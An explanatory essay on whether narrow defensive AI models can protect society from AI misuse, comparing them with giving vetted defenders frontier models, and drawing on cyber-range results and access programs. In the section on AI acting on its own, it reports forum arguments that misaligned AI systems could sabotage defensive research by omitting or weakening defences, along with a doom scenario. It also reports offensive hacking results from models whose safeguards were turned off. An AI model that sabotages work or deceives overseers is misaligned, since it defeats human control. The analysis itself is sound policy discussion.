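# Narrow AI Models for Defense: Can They Protect Society Against AI Misuse at Low Risk?

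## What narrow defensive models are

A narrow defensive model is an AI model that does one protective job. It might flag a suspicious card payment, check an order of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, look for flaws in software or spot a forged video. Banks, email providers and security companies have used such models for many years. The newer proposal is to build many more of them because criminals and hostile states can use general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, for fraud, hacking and perhaps biological weapons. Its backers hope that society could withstand such attacks without giving everyone who needs protection access to the most capable general systems.

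The idea now appears in international research agendas such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its ways to make society more resilient include shifting the balance between attack and defense toward safety, often with AI systems that specialize in defensive uses. The degree of specialization can vary widely, and much of the disagreement about these models is over how specialized they are.

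### From a fraud classifier to a frontier model

The simplest defensive models are classifiers with a single task. A bank's fraud model takes facts about a card payment (the amount, the shop, the hour, and how these compare with the cardholder's habits) and returns one number, the estimated probability of fraud. The bank trains it on past payments that it knows were fraudulent or legitimate. The model can't write emails or code. A thief who stole it would learn something about which payments it fails to flag, but not much else. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists fraud detection as a defensive application of AI, along with intrusion detection (watching a computer network for signs of a break-in).

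Small language models for one field are further along the scale. A developer starts with a language model that has a few billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trains it further on text from a field such as computer security. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, one such model, can summarize a threat report, sort alerts by urgency or explain what a suspicious script does. Organizations can run a model of this size on their own machines, which matters to a hospital or bank that must keep its data on site.

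A specialized version of a frontier model differs from a narrow model, even when developers market the two in similar terms. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. To specialize one, a developer adds data, tools or training for one field while keeping nearly all of the model's general ability, as Google did with Sec-Gemini, an experimental security variant of Gemini. Most concerns about the general model therefore still apply to the specialized version.

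At the far end, the defender uses an unmodified general frontier model. Its defensive purpose comes from its instructions and its scaffold, the software around the model that selects its input, gives it tools and checks its output. Google's Big Sleep, an agent built on Gemini, searches for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) mentions that Big Sleep reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025, a claim that comes from Google itself.

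Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines narrow AI as AI that performs only one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. By that definition, the fraud classifier is narrow, but the security language model isn't, because it does dozens of different jobs. The debate about defensive models requires a looser definition: a narrow model is one that its developer trained or specialized for one domain or task and whose general capabilities are below the frontier. This definition includes the small security model and excludes the specialized frontier variant.

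The looser meaning is workable, but its boundaries aren't fixed. As frontier models improve, a specialized frontier variant can become a narrow model within a year or two without anyone changing its parameters. People who can download a model's parameters can also retrain it for a purpose its developer never intended, so Corsi and colleagues treat adaptability as a separate property.

Corsi and colleagues also distinguish the breadth of a model's capabilities (how many domains it works in) from their depth (how good it is within a domain). AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has little breadth but great depth. They think that depth could help people discover new treatments and also design harmful biological agents. A model's risk therefore depends on which skills it has as well as how many.

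### Protection first: the history of the idea

The reasoning behind such models predates them. Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this differential technological development. In biology, this meant developing vaccines, sensors and diagnostics well before biological weapons.

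Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the idea closer to a policy tool. They modeled it on climate policy, in which governments advance low-emission technology to head off a known harm. They identified defensive technologies, safety technologies, and substitutes for the risky technology itself as risk-reducing technologies worth advancing. The approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they judged that both are sometimes possible. They renamed the approach in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

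Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, added the political condition that building technologies to shift the balance toward defense should not give more power to central authorities. He set this out in his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) covered, and restated it in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration.

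It can be hard to tell which technologies count as protective. Bostrom himself included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up, since it might shorten the dangerous gap between harmful nanotechnology and defenses against it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people today would agree. He gives other examples on which well-informed people disagree. Many analysts held that a missile shield, though it looks purely defensive, would make a first strike more tempting for the country it protects. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side.

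Nielsen grants that the question is often easy to answer for present-day technology. For example, nobody disputes that flame-retardant building materials are defensive. The hard cases are long-run bets on new technologies. A fraud classifier seems to be an easy case, like the building materials, while a model that finds software flaws is probably a hard one, like the missile shield.

### The offense-defense balance and resilience

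Both Buterin's program and the Singapore document rely on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with defending against it. Scholars of international relations first used the concept to judge how likely states are to go to war. According to Bengio and colleagues, when the balance shifts toward defenders, attacks take more resources or do less damage. The balance differs from one domain to the next, and a new tool can shift it toward either side. Software that finds vulnerabilities, for example, is called dual-use because it helps a company patch them and also helps an intruder choose where to break in.

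Corsi and colleagues suspect that attackers start with an advantage in many AI applications, because exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than defending everything at once, and defenders have to keep adapting as attackers change their methods. Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no measurements for it. It suggests that attackers may keep an advantage even when both sides have equally good tools.

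Societal resilience is the broader goal. As Bengio and colleagues define it, a resilient society can do four things about the shocks and harms that general-purpose AI brings: resist them, absorb them, recover from them and adapt to them. For cyberattacks, their examples run as follows:

- Resisting means making an attack less likely or less severe before it occurs, for instance with multi-factor authentication, or by finding and patching weaknesses.
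- Absorbing means keeping critical functions going during the attack. Network segmentation does this by cutting infected systems off from the rest.
- Recovering can mean restoring data from offline backups, so that a hospital or a city doesn't have to pay a ransom.
- Adapting means changing the system for next time, through incident reporting or through incentives for better security.

Most of these measures involve no AI. Narrow models clearly fit some of them, such as screening DNA orders, which Bengio and colleagues classify as resistance, and detecting fake media in real time, which they classify as absorption. They find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms, and they describe algorithms for detecting AI-generated content as nascent.

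Other definitions of resilience focus on what happens after an attack or other shock. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) cites one that defines resilience as the ability of communities to cope with external stresses, and notes that the term is contested. Even the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves out "resist". The difference matters when assessing what narrow models contribute, because much of their work is stopping attacks before they succeed, which might not count as resilience if the term only covers coping.

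### Changing AI or adapting to it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) offers a clear way to place defensive models among responses to AI risk, which it divides into two groups. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them. Adaptation interventions take the existing capabilities and their spread as given, and reduce the harm that follows. Climate policy has the same split between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

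Their framework follows a harm through five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, the sending of a message written to fool one particular person. A criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages to employees of an arms manufacturer, gets into the company's files and sells them to a foreign state. Society can step in at each stage:

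1. Development. The AI company could decline to build certain capabilities, or train the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably.
2. Diffusion. The company could offer the model only through its own servers, where it can cut off customers who break the rules.
3. Use. The arms manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments could make punishment a credible threat. Bernardi and colleagues call this avoidance.
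4. Initial harm. The messages arrive, but trained staff and software that warns of suspected phishing stop some of them from working. Strict limits on who can open sensitive files help too. This is defense in the framework's narrow sense.
5. Impact. The files are gone, but the company had planted misleading documents among them, so the buyer gets less than it paid for. This is remedy.

The narrow model in this story is the warning software at stage four. It may be a very good measure, but it is one of many, and several of the others would still work if it failed. Bernardi and colleagues intend their framework to help people think of measures, and they don't claim that any particular measure on their lists is effective.

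They do argue that society will have to rely more on the later stages over time, mainly because AI gets cheaper to build. One estimate put the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.6 million or more; two years later, a company called Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Development and diffusion get harder to control as these numbers grow, and people who can download a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Such controls also block good uses, since a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to students as well as to terrorists.

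Defensive models fit a little awkwardly into this scheme. Adaptation assumes a fixed stock of AI capabilities in the world, but building a defensive model adds to that stock. The addition hardly matters for a phishing filter, but it could matter a great deal for a model that finds software vulnerabilities, which would then belong at stage four for the protection it gives and at stage one for the capability it creates. The framework also doesn't favor small models. Bernardi and colleagues recommend defensive AI partly because frontier systems are ahead of widely available ones, and defenders could use that lead.

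### Detection rates, false alarms and precision

Many defensive models are detectors, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's usefulness. Three other numbers are more informative. The detection rate is the share of malicious items the detector flags, the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious.

Suppose a bank's model checks 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It catches 99% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

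| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All payments | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The model raises about 10,100 alarms, of which 99 are correct, so its precision is about 1%. If an employee needs five minutes to check each alarm, the bank spends roughly 840 hours to find 99 frauds.

The cause is the rarity of fraud. If *p* is the share of items that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

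precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, false alarms (the second term of the denominator) far outnumber correct ones. A better detection rate barely helps, because even at 100% the bank catches only one more fraud and precision stays at about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% reduces false alarms to about 100, so roughly half of all alarms are correct.

The formula also explains why laboratory results can mislead. Researchers often test detectors on sets with equal numbers of malicious and harmless examples. On such a set, the same model would have 99% precision, with the same detection and false positive rates as before. To interpret a published precision figure, readers therefore need to know what share of the test items were malicious.

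A detector with low precision can still be useful. A bank can respond to an alarm with an automatic text message asking the customer to confirm the payment, which costs almost nothing. It can also pass flagged payments to a second, slower check. If that check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both would flag about 98 frauds and 100 honest payments, raising precision to about 50%. The gain is usually smaller because two detectors tend to make mistakes on the same unusual cases. A false alarm that freezes someone's account or delays a laboratory's DNA order does much more harm, and there the false positive rate may determine whether anyone keeps using the detector.

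### What a test would have to measure

The claim that narrow models can protect society at low risk is too vague to test as stated. Protection should mean preventing harm, such as stolen money or successful intrusions. Benchmark scores are at best a proxy for that.

The benefit also depends on what the defender already has. A small model that finds 80% of the flaws a frontier model finds is a large gain for a town council that had nothing before, but it is worth little to a software company that already has the frontier model, unless the small model is so much cheaper that the company can check far more code.

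Risk should also be measured against a baseline. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. A flaw-finding model adds little risk if attackers can already download a better one, and much more if it is the first such model they can get.

To assess a model for a given threat, we need to know how much harm it prevents, how much the defender would have prevented with the best available alternative, and how much the model adds to what attackers can already do.

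## The case that narrow models can protect society at low risk

The case for narrow defensive models draws on three writers with different concerns. Anthony Aguirre wants to keep people from losing control of AI, Vitalik Buterin wants defenses that don't depend on a central authority, and Ali Nouri wants protection against malicious uses of AI. None makes the whole argument, but their reasons complement each other fairly well.

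### Aguirre's Tool AI

Aguirre (2025), a physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger of advanced AI comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that has all three at or above the level of the best humans. He thinks nobody could reliably control a system that exceeds humans in all three, and he wants governments to prevent such systems by capping the computing power used to train and run AI. Instead, he proposes "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine all three properties.

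In the chapter on these tools, Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he grades systems by how many of the properties they have:

- Systems with one property worry him least. An auction-bidding bot acts on its own but is neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak. AlphaGo plays superhuman Go and does nothing else.
- Systems with two properties are more widely useful and riskier, and people will have to put major effort into managing them.
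- Systems with all three at a high level should stay unbuilt, at least until people know how to make them safe.

A tool in this sense can still be dangerous. Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw, which can maim its owner but, unlike a pet tiger, cannot attack.

He thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping at tools. Many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognize speech or make scientific predictions, are already narrow. The world has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, and he would rather give them better tools than build artificial replacements. He accepts that some cures would arrive later and calls this a real loss. But if AGI offers some enormous benefit that tools can't, people can still get it once they know how to build AGI safely, whereas they might never recover from building it too early. This argument works best if everyone waits, so his proposal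 depends heavily on caps that governments can enforce.

Aguirre also sets a demanding standard for control, in which people make the key decisions themselves and any autonomy a system has comes with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes for mathematical proofs that a program has some property, for instance that a human can shut it down. Today researchers can prove only simple properties of quite short programs. For most narrow models, then, the case for controllability rests on their limited scope and on human oversight.

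His answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "maybe". He limits his optimism to systems about as capable as the best ones of early 2025. He also wants strong restrictions on which models developers release publicly, since users can strip out the safeguards.

### Buterin's defensive technologies

Buterin's reasons are partly political. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that free societies do better where attack is hard. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive while most power stayed with its provinces. Better defense also reduces the need for intrusive policing. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to violate people's privacy in pursuit of hackers. He divides defense into four kinds:

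| Kind of defense | Technologies he names | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Infrastructure that survives broken supply chains, satellite internet | Very little |
| Biological | Air filtering, far-ultraviolet lamps, wastewater monitoring, faster vaccines | Spotting outbreaks in public data |
| Cyber | Browsers that isolate programs, hardened operating systems, cryptography | Finding bugs and verifying code |
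| Information | Crowd-written fact checks, prediction markets, scam detectors | Checking messages for the user |

Cyber defense covers attacks where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is. Information defense covers less clear cases, such as disputed claims in the news. Most of these technologies need little AI, so narrow models are only one part of a much larger program. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss a related idea, "sanctuary technology", which keeps people safe without taking away their freedom to act.

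Buterin applied this thinking to superintelligence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) kills nearly everyone in 2030 with a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI in this scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. He argues that defenders should benefit too if technology advances that fast.

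Buterin gives rough estimates for the biological part. Epidemiologists measure contagiousness by R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out if countermeasures push the effective number below 1. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and a modest immune boost by 1.5. Multiplying these gives 18. He offers a range of 10 to 20 and claims that this would stop even measles. Estimates of R0 for measles usually run from 12 to 18, so a 10-fold reduction wouldn't be enough, though an 18-fold reduction would just about stop it. The multiplication also assumes that nearly everyone adopts the measures and that their effects don't overlap, but someone quarantined at home gains nothing from clean air at the office.

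Buterin expects software defenders to win in the long run. Developers can run a bug-finding AI on their code before they release it, and once they have fixed every flaw it can find, an attacker with the same tool finds nothing. *Cybersecurity and AI* describes the limiting case, in which an ideal defender's system has no vulnerabilities, so even an ideal attacker can't break in. It also predicts many dramatic AI-enabled incidents unless security practices change substantially. Buterin concedes that he is more optimistic than most experts, and that in the short term an attacker with sole access to the best bug finder would find plenty of flaws. His evidence for falling bug rates is a trendline from a survey he had an AI tool compile, which is weak support for such a strong claim.

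This argument works only if the defender's tool is about as good as the attacker's. The same is true of Buterin's answer to manipulation, which is to give people an AI that runs on their own devices and acts in their interests. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that checks links and rumors on the user's phone. But against a superintelligent persuader, Buterin wants an analyzer that is only slightly less superintelligent. His essays therefore support widely available, user-controlled defensive AI more than they support narrow AI.

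He also does not think that defensive technology is enough if superintelligence is only a few years away. In *d/acc*, he calls this the most compelling criticism of his program. He responds with two stopgaps. One is legal liability, perhaps even for owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. The other is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, which would allow more time to build defenses.

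### The proposal for mission-specific models

Nouri (2025) makes the most direct proposal in *To defend against malicious AI*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that August. He argues that US policy relies on denying advanced chips to rivals and on AI companies making their own models safe. He thinks neither can contain a technology that is easy to copy, since China is building its own chips and anyone can alter an open model. He wants to add models trained for one protective mission, using records of both normal activity and known attacks.

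Nouri points out that banks already use narrow models to catch fraudulent payments, and email providers use them to catch phishing. He proposes extending the approach to other areas. In a power grid, a model could detect abnormal voltages at a substation before they damage equipment. In a DNA synthesis laboratory, a model could compare every order with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production on a match. On social media, models could flag fake images and coordinated bots, although he admits that current detectors aren't keeping up.

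He asks the US government to fund the research, set up a public-private coalition to test the tools, and help small utilities and schools install them. The bank and email examples show that organizations can run such models at scale. He describes what a model could do for the grid and the laboratory but gives no measurements of how much harm it would prevent.

Nouri describes defensive models as agents that operate autonomously and respond before people know anything is wrong, which fits badly with Aguirre's proposal. A grid model that only raises an alarm can do little damage, but one that can also disconnect a substation might cause a blackout by mistake or because an attacker fed it false readings.

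### The argument in four premises

Combining the three accounts gives an argument with four premises:

1. Many defensive tasks are bounded, meaning that the model receives one kind of input and chooses from a few possible answers.
2. Bounded tasks need little general capability.
3. Models with little general capability are small and cheap enough for defenders to run everywhere, on their own machines.
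4. A model without general agency (the ability to pursue goals across many domains) adds little danger.

If all four hold, narrow models can protect a great deal at low risk.

The first premise is most plausible for card payments and DNA orders. It is less plausible for software security, where safely repairing a flaw after finding it can involve a lot of open-ended work. Attackers also change their methods, so a task that looked bounded can grow. The relevant evidence is therefore the error rates of fraud, intrusion and fake-media detectors in real use.

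The second premise doesn't follow from the first, because a question can have a yes-or-no answer and still require broad knowledge. To decide whether an urgent email from the finance director is genuine, a model might need to know who is traveling, how the company pays its suppliers and how the director usually writes. The most relevant evidence comes from direct comparisons of small and frontier models, such as those by the security company AISLE and tests of Cisco's security models.

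Low cost matters mainly because it allows wider coverage. Suppose a town council can afford to check 2% of its code with a frontier model that finds 90% of the flaws in the code it checks, or all of its code with a small model that finds 50%. If the flaws are spread evenly, the frontier model finds 1.8% of the total and the small model finds half. But the small model produces false alarms across all the code, and someone has to check the alarms and repair the real flaws. Evidence about remediation is therefore as relevant to the third premise as prices are.

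The fourth premise has the largest gap. Aguirre's three properties are a guide to whether people can keep control of an AI system. A person who misuses a model supplies the goals and autonomy, and needs the model only for the step they can't do themselves, so a skilled model with no agency could be enough. To test this premise, researchers need to find out what attackers can do with narrow protein-design or flaw-finding models, including after retraining them.

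The last two premises can also conflict. If defenders run a model on their own machines, its developer may be unable to monitor its use or withdraw it. This matters most for models that find vulnerabilities. Aguirre would restrict the public release of powerful tools. Buterin worries more about one actor getting far ahead of everyone else, so he favors spreading the technology, though he does not want to speed up frontier AI just because it is open source.

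### Human misuse and AI acting on its own

A criminal who uses AI has limited money, time and skill. If a bank blocks most of a gang's fraudulent payments, the gang may give up or earn less, so incomplete protection is still valuable. Nouri's proposal is mainly about attackers like this.

Buterin's 2025 essay is about an AI that attacks on its own. He argues that incomplete protection has some value in this case too, because a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. But his defenses work only if the AI does not control all local physical security, cannot hack every defense at once, and does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to resist.

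Critics doubt that these conditions would hold. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the discussion there, the commenter abramdemski pointed out that AI systems would also invent the defensive technologies in the scenario, and that the best of those systems all belong to one coalition. They could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo added that nobody in that ending learns in time how to make an AI loyal, so there is no loyal analyzer to hand out.

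Another commenter, Tom Davidson, replied that such sabotage might be visible. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could retrain the AI. Kokotajlo thinks people would disagree about whether an omission was sabotage or an honest judgment. Davidson himself thinks a company is unlikely to go to this much trouble.

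A defender of narrow tools can also reply that people should build them before any such superintelligence exists. Neither an air filter nor a DNA-screening model that people trained and froze in 2025 depends on the good faith of a later AI. Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines leave more room to develop and deploy defenses. The reply works well for air filters, which remove particles regardless of who designed the virus. It also works to some extent for software with a mathematical proof of security, provided that the proof covers the right property and the hardware behaves as expected. It is much weaker for detectors, because a far more intelligent attacker could look for methods that a frozen model doesn't recognize. Updating the detector would require help from trustworthy AI systems, which critics say people wouldn't have.

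The coalition objection is weak against tools for stopping human misuse, since a bank's fraud model shares no goal with a fraudster's chatbot. Two other doubts from the same discussion do apply to these tools. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep", meaning to make potential victims harder to attack, rather than hunt down attackers. Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder through the police because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible, and Buterin himself rejected a world of literal body armor in a 2023 essay. For some threats, catching attackers may therefore work better than any protective model.

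The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will build defenses in time. He asks where the AI is that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built one before the problem appeared. His doubt is about incentives, a problem that small models only partly address. Banks buy fraud detection because fraud costs them money, but a small water utility may have neither the budget nor the staff to install even a free model.

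## The case that defenders need the most capable models first

A water utility that manages to install a free model may still be vulnerable if attackers have a better one. Buterin's argument about software has the same weakness. Others, including the AI company Anthropic, therefore want defenders to get the most capable models before attackers can use anything comparable. They argue this mainly for software, where both sides search the same code for the same flaws.

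### The timing argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. A closed model, whose parameters its developer keeps private, acquires a new skill, such as finding flaws that earlier models missed. The developer can choose who uses it.
2. Defenders who get access search their software, repair the flaws they find and send out updates.
3. Some months later, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, reaches the same level. Attackers can run it in private, without its safeguards.
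4. The attackers find little, because defenders have already repaired most of what a model at that level can find.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes the months between the arrival of a closed model and that of its open-weight counterpart as "preparation time" for defenders.

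Call this lag *L*. If a defender waits *a* months for access and then needs *r* months to find a flaw, repair it and install the update, the repair is in time only if

*a* + *r* < *L*.

If the lag is five months, a company that waits two months for access and needs two for repairs finishes with a month to spare. If it waits four months, attackers have a month to use the flaw. Waiting for access can therefore do as much harm as slow repairs.

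The lag may not delay attackers who don't depend on public models, such as a state that trains its own model or steals one. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues against treating Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a single, containable breakthrough. By then OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had reported significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. The commentary predicts that the capability will spread. So defenders gain preparation time mostly against criminals and less wealthy states, and they may have no head start over the best-equipped attackers.

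### How long the lag is

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each one, it looked for closed models with comparable results and counted the months between the release dates. The tests included 70 short tasks, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a compiled program does, and a set of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

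| Open-weight model | Test | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The last row of the table doesn't fit that range, since DeepSeek V4-Pro had not caught up with a model that was already seven months old and had never been the best at hacking. The estimate is for the best open-weight model available, which is the relevant one if attackers can choose which model to use. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a similar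 range of 4 to 8 months for AI capabilities in general, based on other organizations' data.

AISI treats the results from the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The ranges also had no security staff trying to stop the attack. But AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full capabilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The larger uncertainty is how long open models will take to catch up in future. The comparison shows only how long they took to reach the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. One later test, of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggests that they may take longer. AISI and its US counterpart,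 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how far the model got toward working exploits for 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models. It also helped with attacks without refusing.

Price also matters because attackers have limited budgets. At advertised prices, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro made the least progress, but an attacker may accept a lower success rate if they can try about 70 targets with it for the price of one with Claude Opus.

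### The British warning of December 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied this reasoning to a result in December 2026. AISI had built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defenses than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't plant any route into it. Models started without login details and had to take control of the Windows systems in the research department.

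OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A typical success by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. These results support the first step of the timing argument, since the newer models reliably did something the older one could not.

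The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a blog post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes his forecast that hacking skills comparable to Astra's will likely reach open models during 2027. He used a lag of 4 to 6 months, slightly shorter than AISI's published range. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the post, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. On Haigh's figures, an open equivalent would arrive between about March and May 2027.

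Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also warned against reading too much into the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network for intruders. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result doesn't show that a model could get past a competent security team.

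His advice was mostly old. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he told organizations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix flaws within hours, use passkeys and keep tested backups. Hardly any of this requires a frontier model, so an organization can use the preparation time well even without early access from an AI company.

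The NCSC also thinks frontier AI matters for defense. In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, it said that keeping pace with frontier AI would almost certainly be critical to resilience over the following decade. The agency runs Project DROMOS, which uses frontier AI to look for vulnerabilities in government code. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* says the project's pilot found hundreds of potential issues, but doesn't say how many were real.

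### How developers give defenders a head start

Giving vetted defenders a capable model earlier than everyone else, or with fewer restrictions, is called differential access. The best-documented example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic had decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Instead, it gave the model to selected organizations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms:

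- The twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.
- More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.
- Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes.
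- It gave another $4 million to organizations that support open-source software.

The choice of partners follows from the timing argument. These companies make the operating systems, browsers and network equipment that nearly everyone else uses. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a school that installs the update is safer even if nobody there has heard of Mythos. A few hundred participants could therefore protect a very large number of people, as long as those people install updates.

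Anthropic then widened the program. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries joined on June 2, eight weeks after the launch partners. If open-weight models had matched Mythos Preview after 4 to 7 months, the launch partners' head start would have ended between August and November, and the June group would have had only about two to five months. On October 6, Anthropic moved existing members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

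Mosk, an economist, found that companies with early access to Mythos more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian technology companies without it. He also notes that Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese- and Russian-controlled companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky, although people in many countries use their products. Independent researchers, who are paid for each valid flaw they report in companies' software, didn't get Mythos either.

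OpenAI also separates public access from vetted access. Mosk notes that both companies block high-risk security uses in their public models and offer less restricted versions to vetted professionals. After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the released model had stricter safeguards, and that customers who wanted wider access had to pass extra checks.

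Developers don't always have the final say over who can use their models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that the Trump administration shut down access to a later model, Mythos 5, before allowing Anthropic to offer it again to a limited group of approved organizations. The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. A defender who relies on a frontier model could lose access to it at short notice for reasons unrelated to the defender.

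### Whether restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers

Jaya Baloo thinks restricting access to cyber-capable AI models mostly hurts defenders. She is chief operating officer and chief information security officer of AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. In the Help Net Security interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she argues that policymakers wrongly assume attackers and defenders start from similar positions. She says defenders are short of time, staff and tools, and have to follow budgets and purchasing rules that usually don't constrain attackers.

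She adds that nobody can separate the offensive and defensive uses of these skills. A security team can't judge how urgent a flaw is without understanding how an attacker would use it, so a model that refuses to discuss attacks is a poor defensive tool. Large companies can hire specialists to compensate, but small companies and public agencies that can't afford them might have used the model instead. She cites the 1990s export controls on encryption, which she says mainly delayed defenders.

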